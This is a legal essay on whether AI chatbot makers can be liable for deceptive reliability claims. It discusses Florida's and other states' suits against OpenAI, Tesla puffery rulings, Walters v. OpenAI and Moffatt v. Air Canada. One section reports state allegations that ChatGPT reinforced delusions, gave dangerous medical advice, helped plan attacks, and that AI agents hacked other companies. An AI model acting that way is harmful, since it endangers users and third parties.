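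OpenAI can cite the FTC's proposed footnote on hallucinations in its defence. But the footnote is not final, and it makes an exception for companies that misrepresent how often hallucinations occur, which is close to what Florida alleges.

Florida seeks damages, restitution, an injunction, its legal costs and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any unlawful gains. It also seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI has said publicly that its models' accuracy will never reach 100%, so it cannot easily claim that it did not know about the errors. However, it can argue that the statement shows it did not hide them.

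The size of any penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If the court counted one violation per user, the maximum would be $10 billion for every million users. The maximum would be far lower if the court counted advertisements instead.

### Why a demonstration is better evidence than a mission statement

Florida also quotes OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" and its description of safety as core to that mission. These statements are weak evidence that OpenAI made a claim about reliability. A hospital whose mission is to cure disease has not lied when a patient dies. To show that a mission statement is false, a state would normally have to prove that the company was not really pursuing the aim. A reader can also hardly infer from OpenAI's mission how well ChatGPT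 will identify a disease in wheat.

A demonstration shows the product doing a particular job for someone with needs like the viewer's. The advertiser shows it so that viewers will expect a similar result, and a court can compare that expectation with what customers get. The Colgate-Palmolive and Kraft cases both depended partly on what viewers saw on screen.

The FTC's endorsement guides may help Florida. When an advertisement features a customer's good experience with an important aspect of a product, the FTC generally takes it to imply that other customers can expect much the same. The advertiser must have evidence that the result is typical, or clearly disclose what customers can generally expect. If the farmers and tamale makers are real customers, Florida could ask what evidence OpenAI has that ordinary users get similar results.

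A company's failure to mention errors is also more likely to mislead when it demonstrates its product. Readers do not expect an error rate in OpenAI's mission statement, but if the company shows a string of successful repairs and diagnoses and never mentions a failure, it may be telling a half-truth, as the makers of Geritol did.

OpenAI could object that every company shows its product working, and that viewers know car makers don't film breakdowns. But a driver notices when a car won't start. A farmer who gets a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT may spray the wrong chemical and learn of the mistake only when the crop fails, if at all. Viewers can allow for failures they have experienced, but they have much less experience of errors they rarely detect.

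Florida must also prove that the product OpenAI advertised was unreliable, but OpenAI keeps replacing that product. The state notes that newer models can search the web, while earlier ones relied only on their training. The study of news errors it cites came out in October 2025, before the farming campaign began in 2026. OpenAI will probably argue that the figures describe older versions. Florida would have a stronger case if it tested the model that viewers of the campaign would have used, on the kinds of task the campaign showed.

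### The eight suits of October 2026

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They coordinated, but each filed a separate case in their own state's courts, so the eight courts could reach different conclusions. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

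These states say that OpenAI deceived adults about safety. According to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, they accuse the company of undermining safety in pursuit of profit while misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Florida's deception count uses almost the same words, so the other states may have borrowed from it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks. They also complain about dangers to children and about AI agents that hacked into other companies.

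Florida's reliability theory starts with advertisements, whereas the eight states put more weight on the chatbot's design. As Platformer describes their argument, OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. This comes close to the idea that a chatbot's manner leads people to believe what it tells them, but the false message the states mainly identify is that ChatGPT is safe. A chatbot can be unreliable without being unsafe, and the eight states are pursuing dangerous errors, such as wrongly saying that two drugs are safe to take together, rather than errors such as giving the wrong year for a battle.

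One commentator, Kampmark (2026), writes in *Defective Products* that the eight states also accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as reliable, but the news reports and the attorneys general's announcements emphasize safety. A claim about safety testing is easier to check than a claim of general reliability. A court can compare OpenAI's public statements about its testing with its internal records, without deciding how many wrong answers make a chatbot unreliable.

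The states' laws also differ in what they require. Nebraska sued under three statutes, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Its Consumer Protection Act bans deceptive practices in general terms, much like Section 5. Its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act lists particular kinds of deception, such as representing that a product has uses or benefits it does not have. An advertisement that shows ChatGPT doing a job would fit that description more easily than a general assurance about safety. The third statute, the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, concerns children.

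Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act bans deception even if no one was misled. But if a company left out a material fact, the state must also show that the company intended others to rely on the omission. This requirement could matter a good deal, because Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to warn properly about a chatbot that has given false medical advice. Florida's test for a misleading omission does not require that intent.

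The eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages, Xinhua reports. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Such a pause would go well beyond correcting an advertisement. Texas later sued OpenAI and Altman over harmful advice and addictive design (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

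### OpenAI's response and the state of the cases

When Florida sued, OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment, according to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). In October it responded to the eight states by pointing to its protections for younger users, including parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it had introduced in August. It told reporters that "while no system can be perfect", it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also said it wanted AI policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

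This statement deals with children and says almost nothing about whether OpenAI misled adults. The remark about perfection does not answer Florida, which does not accuse OpenAI of promising a perfect product. In court, the company will probably argue that its demonstrations were truthful and that its warnings and terms of use told people to expect mistakes. (Two cases discussed below show when such warnings have protected a company.)

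No ruling on a motion to dismiss appears to have been reported in any of these cases. Such a motion asks the judge to end a case at the start because the defendant would not have broken the law even if the accusations were true. The judge would therefore decide whether a reasonable viewer could take the farm and tamale campaigns as a claim of general reliability, not whether viewers actually did.

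OpenAI is unlikely to deny that it ran the campaigns or that Altman made his remark about experts, since both are public. Florida still has to prove what they implied, that the implied claim was false, and that OpenAI knew or should have known it was misleading people. In its complaint, the state alleges from its own knowledge what OpenAI and Altman said in public. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for accusations they believe but have not yet proved.

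## Tesla's Autopilot name and the defence of puffery

If Florida's case against OpenAI goes ahead, the company will probably call Altman's remark about "Ph.D. level experts" puffery. A seller needs no evidence for puffery, because the law does not treat it as a factual claim. Judges can often decide whether a statement is puffery just by reading the advertisement, before any trial.

Courts have rarely had to apply the puffery defence to chatbot slogans, but they have considered it for Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla has sold this software as "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The software can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Authorities in California and Germany have had to decide what buyers understand the two names to mean.

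### California's case against the names

In 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. The case came to cover material that Tesla had published since May 2021, mostly on its website. This included the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it argued that Tesla had presented its cars as having, or potentially having, something equivalent to autonomous driving. The cars could not drive autonomously when Tesla published the material, and they still could not when the DMV decided the case.

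According to Electrek (2026), Tesla responded that the DMV had known about the names for years and that the state law behind the case violated the First Amendment. Neither argument was about how drivers understood the names.

Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge named in Liedtke's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla. She wrote that its naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

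Her remark matters to the puffery defence, which advertisers usually base on vagueness. An aircraft's autopilot flies the plane while the pilots keep watch, so Tesla could say that the name was accurate. Many drivers, however, might picture a car that needs no watching. The name is therefore ambiguous between two fairly definite meanings, rather than vague. Under the FTC's rule, a seller is liable if one reasonable meaning is false.

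Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or face the dealer suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

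The DMV accepted the bracketed "Supervised" as enough to correct the name, but Germany's transport ministry did not. In October 2026 it called the whole name misleading because the system does not fully take over driving. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", but Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that it has kept the old name in the United States. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's new German page still advertises the system as "7x safer" than human drivers and explains in a footnote that the comparison is with an estimated US average. Tesla could hardly defend this numerical comparison as puffery.

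### What US judges made of Tesla's promises

California drivers have also sued Tesla in federal court. One of them, Thomas LoSavio, paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two software packages, including Full Self-Driving, on his new Model S. He said he had relied on Tesla's statement to customers, on its website and in a newsletter, that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. He said he had also relied on chief executive Elon Musk's October 2016 prediction that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

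In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed LoSavio to continue with claims based on those two statements. She dismissed claims about self-driving features that Tesla had promised for an unspecified future date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay ADvised* (2024) explains that LoSavio had not alleged that Tesla gave a specific timeline for them or knew that its timeline was unrealistic.

Nobody can show that a promise of full self-driving is late if it has no date, although engineers can test whether a car's cameras and computer are good enough to deliver it. In 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of some customers who had bought the package.

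Lin dealt with puffery more directly in August 2025, when she certified the case as a class action so that thousands of buyers could sue together. Tesla cited testimony from a few customers that they took the hardware statement as "mere puffery". Lin rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's order, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). The test is whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the statement, so some buyers' scepticism did not matter. She accepted the opinion of a marketing expert who had not yet surveyed any consumers. He thought buyers would care about the statement because the promise was clear and central to the product and came from Tesla and Musk, who were credible on the subject.

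Tesla also argued that its cautions had cancelled out the claim. It had told buyers that self-driving depended on "validation and regulatory approval". Lin answered that a buyer could accept this and still believe the hardware was ready. Tesla's manuals described the software as driver assistance, but they covered what the car could do at the time, while the disputed statement was about what its hardware would eventually allow.

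On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the class certification. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. By Tesla's figures, more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page, where the hardware statement appeared. Lin had discounted this comparison, assuming that many visitors came to the site for something other than the software.

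The appeals court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Lin's remarks show how one trial judge approached puffery, but she made them in an order that no longer stands.

Another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, was willing to consider much looser language in an individual lawsuit, *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He held that the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading in itself. The plaintiffs had alleged that Tesla employees were worried about it and that German regulators had asked the company to change it. (Germany's motor transport authority did so in October 2016, as DW reported in *Germany to Tesla* (2016).)

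Chhabria also thought Musk could have misled consumers by calling Autopilot "probably better" than a human driver and self-driving "basically a solved problem". Courts do not usually treat predictions as fraud, but Chhabria reasoned that consumers might reasonably rely on predictions from the head of a major car company, who could be expected to have special knowledge. He was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim.

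Investors who sued Tesla over similar remarks did worse. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed their case in September 2024. She found most of the statements too general to sue over, not false when made, or protected as predictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). US securities law has a safe harbour for companies' predictions, which they cannot use against customers who sue under consumer law.

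### "Autopilot" in the Munich courts

The German litigation began when the Wettbewerbszentrale, an association that enforces fair competition, sued Tesla's German subsidiary. In July 2020 a regional court in Munich found Tesla's advertising for the Model 3 misleading, as the law firm Spirit Legal describes in *Palo Alto, we have a problem*. The court prohibited Tesla from repeating the statements, including its use of "Autopilot". Commenting on the judgment, Ayad and Schuster (2020) warned that confused terminology must not lead drivers to misunderstand their own role or overestimate what the car can do.

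Tesla won most of its appeal. It argued that the context on its website made clear that "Autopilot" did not mean autonomous driving, and the Higher Regional Court of Munich agreed, according to Basic Thinking (2022). The one exception was that Tesla has to be more careful when it refers to features its cars will have in the future, according to electrive's *Autopilot doesn't keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022). In July 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to hear a further appeal, so the ruling is final.

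Tesla's argument succeeded in Germany because the court accepted that the surrounding text explained what "Autopilot" meant. The company therefore did not need a puffery defence, which would have treated the name as empty praise. In California, Cox also judged material mainly from Tesla's website, but she concluded that the ambiguity misled people. The two were considering different advertisements under different laws. The German court also had to assume an average consumer who is observant and circumspect, and therefore more likely to read the explanation below a product's name.

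### How praise becomes a factual claim

American courts word the puffery test differently, but they usually ask whether a statement is specific enough to prove true or false, and whether a reasonable buyer would rely on it. The Ninth Circuit applied the first question to grass seed advertising in *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997). It treated the seller's slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but "50% Less Mowing" as a factual claim because it could be measured.

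A statement can be specific and still be puffery if nobody would take it literally. In a 1963 case, the FTC considered an inflatable swimming aid that its maker advertised as "invisible" under a swimsuit. The device was not literally invisible, but the commissioners doubted that many buyers would expect it to be.

Context can also turn a vague phrase into a factual claim. The leading case is *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's*, which the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided in 2000. The judges held that Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery by itself, because what makes one pizza better than another is a matter of opinion. But Papa John's had also run advertisements contrasting its fresh-tomato sauce and filtered-water dough with those of its competitors. Alongside those comparisons, the slogan became a factual claim that these ingredients made a better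 pizza, which Papa John's could not support.

Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the misleading message affected what people bought. A company suing its competitor has to prove this when a claim is misleading but not literally false. The FTC might have won the same case, since it can often presume materiality.

The intended audience can also affect how a claim is understood. Ford called its Shelby Mustangs "track-ready" and argued that the phrase was puffery. Buyers complained that their cars kept dropping into a low-power "limp mode" on the racetrack and on ordinary roads. *Found on road deceptive* (Tushnet, 2021) describes how the plaintiffs relied on the fact that Ford had aimed the car at racetrack enthusiasts. To a commuter, "track-ready" may just mean fast, but someone who races at weekends would expect the car to keep going on a track.

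### Exaggeration in EU law

Article 5(3) of the EU's directive on unfair practices allows the normal advertising practice of making "exaggerated statements or statements which are not meant to be taken literally". The EU's legislators did not specify whether this depends on what the seller intended or what consumers understood. A court would probably consider how the average consumer understood the statement, as it does in the rest of the test, and would give little weight to the seller's intention.

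This allowance for puffery comes at the end of a paragraph about vulnerable people. If a trader can foresee that a practice will distort the choices only of an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts judge it from the viewpoint of that group's average member. An adult would probably not believe an advertisement for a chatbot that knows everything, but a ten-year-old might, so the company would have a weaker defence if it had aimed the advertisement at children.

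Under Article 12, a court that decides a statement is factual can require the company to prove it. A European judge would therefore probably separate slogans from factual claims much as an American judge would, but with fewer precedents about particular phrases.

### Sorting the AI slogans

In his comment on the FTC's 2026 proposal, Sayyed singles out "Meet your thinking partner", "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery. He calls such language aspirational and unfalsifiable, and says the FTC would turn taglines into binding warranties. He accepts that companies are liable for falsifiable express claims, such as that their software replaces a lawyer or detects weapons.

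He is surely right about "Meet your thinking partner", which makes no claim that a court could measure. A thinking partner might be a colleague who is often wrong but asks good questions, and the phrase even implies that the customer will do some of the thinking.

"Like an expert in your pocket" has a little more content, because people expect an expert to be right about her subject most of the time. But the company names no subject, and "like" signals a loose comparison. The line is probably puffery if it appears alone on a billboard. The FTC could more easily treat DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" as a factual claim because the company named a profession and promised particular legal documents. "Expert in your pocket" could also become a factual claim if the same advertisement showed the product correctly interpreting somebody's blood test.

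Sayyed's description is less convincing for xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion". The phrase only weakly promises accurate answers, since one can seek the truth without finding it. But it also describes the developer's aim, and evidence such as internal instructions to protect a favoured politician could show that description is false. The slogan is therefore more useful for the FTC's theory about hidden aims than for a claim that Grok is reliable.

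Altman's "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is the hardest to classify. Nobody would take it literally, so OpenAI could compare the line to the invisible swimming aid. However, "Ph.D. level" refers to a recognised standard. A customer could take it to mean that GPT-5 can answer exam questions written for doctoral students, which OpenAI might be able to prove, or that it is as dependable as someone with a doctorate in whatever subject comes up, which would be much harder to support.

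A judge who followed Chhabria would also consider the speaker. Altman runs OpenAI and knows its test results, just as Musk could be expected to know how well his cars drove. If "probably better" than a human driver is definite enough to mislead, "Ph.D. level" may be too.

A published benchmark score is a factual claim about how a model performed under stated conditions, so it is not puffery. The company must have the results before it advertises them. A dispute would more likely be about what the score implied, as it was when Workado used a result from academic text to sell a tool for checking marketing copy.

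A stated reduction in hallucinations is also a factual claim, like "50% Less Mowing". When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that with web search on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of its older GPT-4o. A customer who hears only the percentage does not learn how many errors remain, because a 45% reduction could bring the share of answers containing an error from 20% to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%. If the advertising suggested that errors had become rare, OpenAI would have to defend that implied claim separately, and could not call it puffery simply because it contained no number.

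Sayyed assesses the taglines mostly on their own, and the best reply is that companies often advertise with slogans, demonstrations and test results together. The Fifth Circuit held that specific comparisons can give a vague slogan a factual meaning. A chatbot maker that puts "expert" above a medical exam score and a video of a successful diagnosis has told customers fairly clearly what kind of expertise it is claiming.

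The same people still have to see both the slogan and the evidence. A score in a technical report that hardly any customers read would not change the meaning of a billboard. Florida has this problem when it combines Altman's remark with separate advertisements, and the Tesla drivers had similar trouble when the Ninth Circuit asked what each of them had read.

### Why the defence fits a product's conduct poorly

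All the Tesla cases described here concerned the company's marketing. None depended on whether the car's driving was itself a claim of competence, although an hour of smooth driving in heavy traffic might do more than any product name to persuade a driver to stop watching the road.

The judges came closest to this with a promotional video of a Tesla driving itself. Lin dismissed a claim based on the video because the car was driving itself, though allegedly badly, and because Tesla had not promised full autonomy by any date. Chhabria listed what appears to be the same video among the statements that could mislead consumers. They disagreed about whether the footage could deceive anyone, but neither treated it as a boast that viewers would ignore.

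Puffery is a defence because people recognise sales talk and discount it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller has already chosen the chatbot and is not hearing a sales pitch. The chatbot replies with a specific number that a pharmacist could check and that the user intends to rely on. A company could not sensibly describe that answer as vague praise or obvious exaggeration.

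The same is true of the broader message, which a regulator might find in many such answers, that the chatbot is generally reliable. The company has not put this message into words, so a judge has no phrase to examine for vagueness or exaggeration. The company could still argue that users discount a chatbot's confident tone as they discount an advertiser's enthusiasm, but that is a claim about how people actually react, and a survey could disprove it. The company would probably do better to argue that its chatbot's manner makes no claim at all, or that its warnings corrected any false impression.

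Puffery could still be a defence for some of what a chatbot writes about itself. If the chatbot told a user that it loved tax questions and was brilliant at them, the company could defend this as a boast, as it could if the line were in an advertisement. The defence would not cover the tax advice that followed.

A case based on the chatbot's answers would also avoid part of the problem that defeated the Tesla class. The drivers had to show that every buyer had seen one statement on a website, whereas everyone who uses a chatbot reads its answers. But those answers differ between users, so the plaintiffs would have to show that all the answers conveyed the same message about reliability.

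## Walters v. OpenAI and Moffatt v. Air Canada: when a warning protects the company

An AI company that cannot dismiss its claims as puffery can still argue that it warned its users. Two decisions about wrong chatbot answers help show when that argument can succeed. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because of its warnings. A Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada in 2024, even though the chatbot's wrong answer linked to a page with the correct information. Neither case was about deceptive advertising, so only part of the reasoning applies to consumer protection law.

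### An accusation its only reader did not believe

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist at AmmoLand.com, was writing about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. ChatGPT's summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had committed fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which means publishing a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation.

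Riehl was unusually hard to fool. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. He had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. The law professor Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

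Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the undisputed evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that in Georgia a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it to state "actual facts". Cason reasoned that a reasonable reader with Riehl's experience of ChatGPT and the warnings he had received would have checked the accusation before believing it, and Riehl himself never believed it.

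Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman notes that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard. Finally, Walters admitted that he had lost nothing.

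Before the ruling, Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and then passes on the rumour. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he argued that libel law would look very different if a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability. Goldman reaches much the same conclusion from the other side, that if the disclaimers are enough by themselves, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed.

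But Cason did not have to decide whether the warnings were enough by themselves, because Riehl had many other reasons for doubt. *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, likewise says the decision reassures developers only on narrow grounds. Some of the warnings would also have worked less well on a less experienced user. ChatGPT said it could not read the document and then summarized it anyway. OpenAI's expert counted such contradictions among the "red flags" in the conversation, but a newcomer might have concluded that ChatGPT had opened the link after all.

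### The refund rule behind the link

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while looking to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket in each direction and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not cover requests made after travel.

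The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that gave the actual rule. The airline admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this last argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why a customer should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or have to check one part of a website against another.

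Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that a company owe the customer a duty of care and carelessly make an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably rely on it and suffer a loss. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to ten dollars more than the total he used, so he seems to have awarded ten dollars too little.)

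Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada had warned customers that its chatbot could be wrong. Rivers therefore ruled only that correct information elsewhere does not excuse a wrong answer, and he might have treated a visible warning differently. He would still have had to ask why an airline should need to warn customers about answers on its own refund policy, since it wrote the policy and customers can expect it to know the rules. OpenAI, by contrast, had no special knowledge of the lawsuit Riehl asked about.

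DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) pairs Moffatt with the German ruling against the cosmetic clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles for the two doctors who own the clinic. The law firm sees both cases as signs that judges will hold companies to the same standard for a chatbot's statements as for ordinary website text. As in Moffatt, the company's ordinary web pages did not protect it. The clinic's website had credited some of its other doctors with specialist qualifications but never the two owners, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued.

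### Later rulings on Google's AI answers

Google tried to use the Walters decision to get a defamation suit dismissed in Delaware. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck had sued over 22 statements from Google's AI products between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a made-up criminal record. Google argued, among other things, that its warnings would have stopped any reasonable person from relying on the answers.

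Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* in July 2026. She pointed out that Cason had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams had no evidence of what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them, and she declined to rely on Google's word. The FTC would ask much the same questions about a disclaimer in an advertisement.

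Two other differences weakened Google's position. Delaware law does not require that anyone believed the statement, so Starbuck could proceed even if his readers were as skeptical as Riehl. He also accuses Google of deliberately designing its AI to defame him and of doing nothing after he complained. Google cited no case on whether a general warning protects a company against a charge of deliberate falsehood. Starbuck's evidence of deliberate design is thin, because it comes from Google's own chatbot, which supposedly confessed to it. Adams had to assume at this stage that the confession might be true, and she has not found Google liable. Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), so that case will not settle the question.

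German courts disagree about AI search summaries. Four days after the Munich court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims about similar summaries. The law firm Grünecker explains in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that the Berlin judges did not treat such a summary as the search company's own commercial communication because they thought users understand it as information taken from other websites. The firm finds this more realistic than the Munich approach. In October, however, Schebitz (2026) reported in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that a court in Aachen had issued an interim injunction against Google over false claims about a senior doctor in its AI Mode.

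The Berlin decision is closer to consumer law than the Munich one, which was about a company's reputation. It is harder to reconcile with the clinic case. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the judges in that case treated a chatbot's answers as unfair commercial acts under Germany's Unfair Competition Act. The difference may be that the clinic's chatbot was describing the clinic's own doctors to potential patients, whereas a search summary usually describes somebody else's business. ChatGPT falls between the two, because its answers are mostly about other people and things, but it often gives them without showing any website they could have come from.

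### What carries over to consumer protection law

OpenAI will probably cite the Walters decision against Florida, but much of it would not help. Florida, like the FTC, does not have to prove that the company was careless or that anyone lost money. Walters lost partly because he proved neither, and both were among the things Moffatt had to prove.

Cason assumed that the reasonable reader knew what Riehl knew, because ChatGPT had made the accusation only to him. A court applying deception law would ask how ordinary members of the audience understood the company, and misleading a significant minority of them would be enough. The families and small businesses in OpenAI's advertisements include many people who have never caught a chatbot inventing something, so Walters would be a better precedent for a company that sold its chatbot only to AI researchers.

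The average consumer in EU law is somewhat more like Riehl, but the judges in the clinic case did not accept that consumers generally check what a chatbot tells them.

In one respect, a good warning may protect a company better against a customer's consumer claim than against a stranger's defamation claim. The false statement in Walters was that Walters had embezzled money. A notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not deny this, and Walters could not protect himself by reading it. In a consumer case, the false statement would be that ChatGPT's answers are reliable. The notice directly addresses that claim, and it reaches the customer, whom consumer law is meant to protect.

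Moffatt supports consumers against companies' common argument that users should have verified an answer. Rivers held that a customer could reasonably rely on a chatbot's answer without checking it. His reasoning fits a bank's or shop's chatbot that describes the company's own terms. It gives less support to somebody who asked a general chatbot about medieval history, because no company is the obvious authority on that subject.

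### What users agree to and what they see

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI all warn users in their terms against relying on their chatbots' answers. DeepSeek went furthest and told users not to act on the answers at all. OpenAI only tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth", in a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank.

These terms may well help the companies in a contract dispute, because people can be bound by terms they accepted without reading. But liability for deception depends on what consumers actually noticed and understood. None of the four warnings, however frank, would be clear and conspicuous if it appeared only in the terms. Walters is consistent with this, since Riehl had seen the warnings.

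The chat screen is a much better place for a warning. In 2025 ChatGPT carried a line below the message box saying that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. Claude had a similar line asking people to double-check its responses. Both notices were short, in plain language and visible without a click. Their main weakness was their small, pale type. DeepSeek's original "for reference only" was just as well placed but would protect the company less because it was vague, as AGCM said. xAI's warning would count for little unless Grok's users also saw one in the chat.

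Even a prominent notice can correct only the false belief it addresses. "Can make mistakes" is enough to correct the belief that a chatbot is never wrong. But some users may think it is wrong about once in a thousand answers when the true figure for their kind of question is one in ten. They can believe the notice and remain just as mistaken, because it is consistent with both figures. Kraft's small type about its cheese slices at least gave the share of the calcium that was left.

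The companies' best defence is that they also tell people to check the answers. Anyone who does so is protected whatever the error rate, and "check important information" at least suggests that the company does not vouch for the answers that matter most. I expect such a warning to defeat a claim that OpenAI or Anthropic promised perfect accuracy, but it is a much weaker defence to a claim that they gave the impression errors were rare.

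### Warnings that take back the promise

A warning can also fail because it contradicts the company's claims about its product. The FTC told online advertisers in 2013 that a disclosure may limit a claim but cannot keep a claim from being misleading by contradicting it. For example, a shop that sells a coat as waterproof may add that the hood is not. If it instead adds that the coat may let in rain, it contradicts its claim, and customers who bought the coat for wet weather have still been misled.

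The Munich court (LG München I) applied similar reasoning when Google argued that users should check its AI Overviews themselves. It replied that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable and had to read all the links anyway. Google could not easily promote the feature as a way to save time and also expect users to repeat the whole search.

Whether a warning contradicts the promise depends largely on how hard the answer is to check. Someone who asks for the name of a half-remembered film can look it up in seconds, and a programmer can run code to see if it works. The product is almost as useful to them even if they have to check its answers. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have no way to check except to call a pharmacist, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

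A broader disclaimer gives the company more protection on paper, but it is harder to reconcile with any advertisement that shows people using the product. OpenAI advises people not to use ChatGPT as their only source, which still allows them to use it as one of several. DeepSeek's old terms left almost no use for its chatbot, because people generally ask questions to decide what to do or believe.

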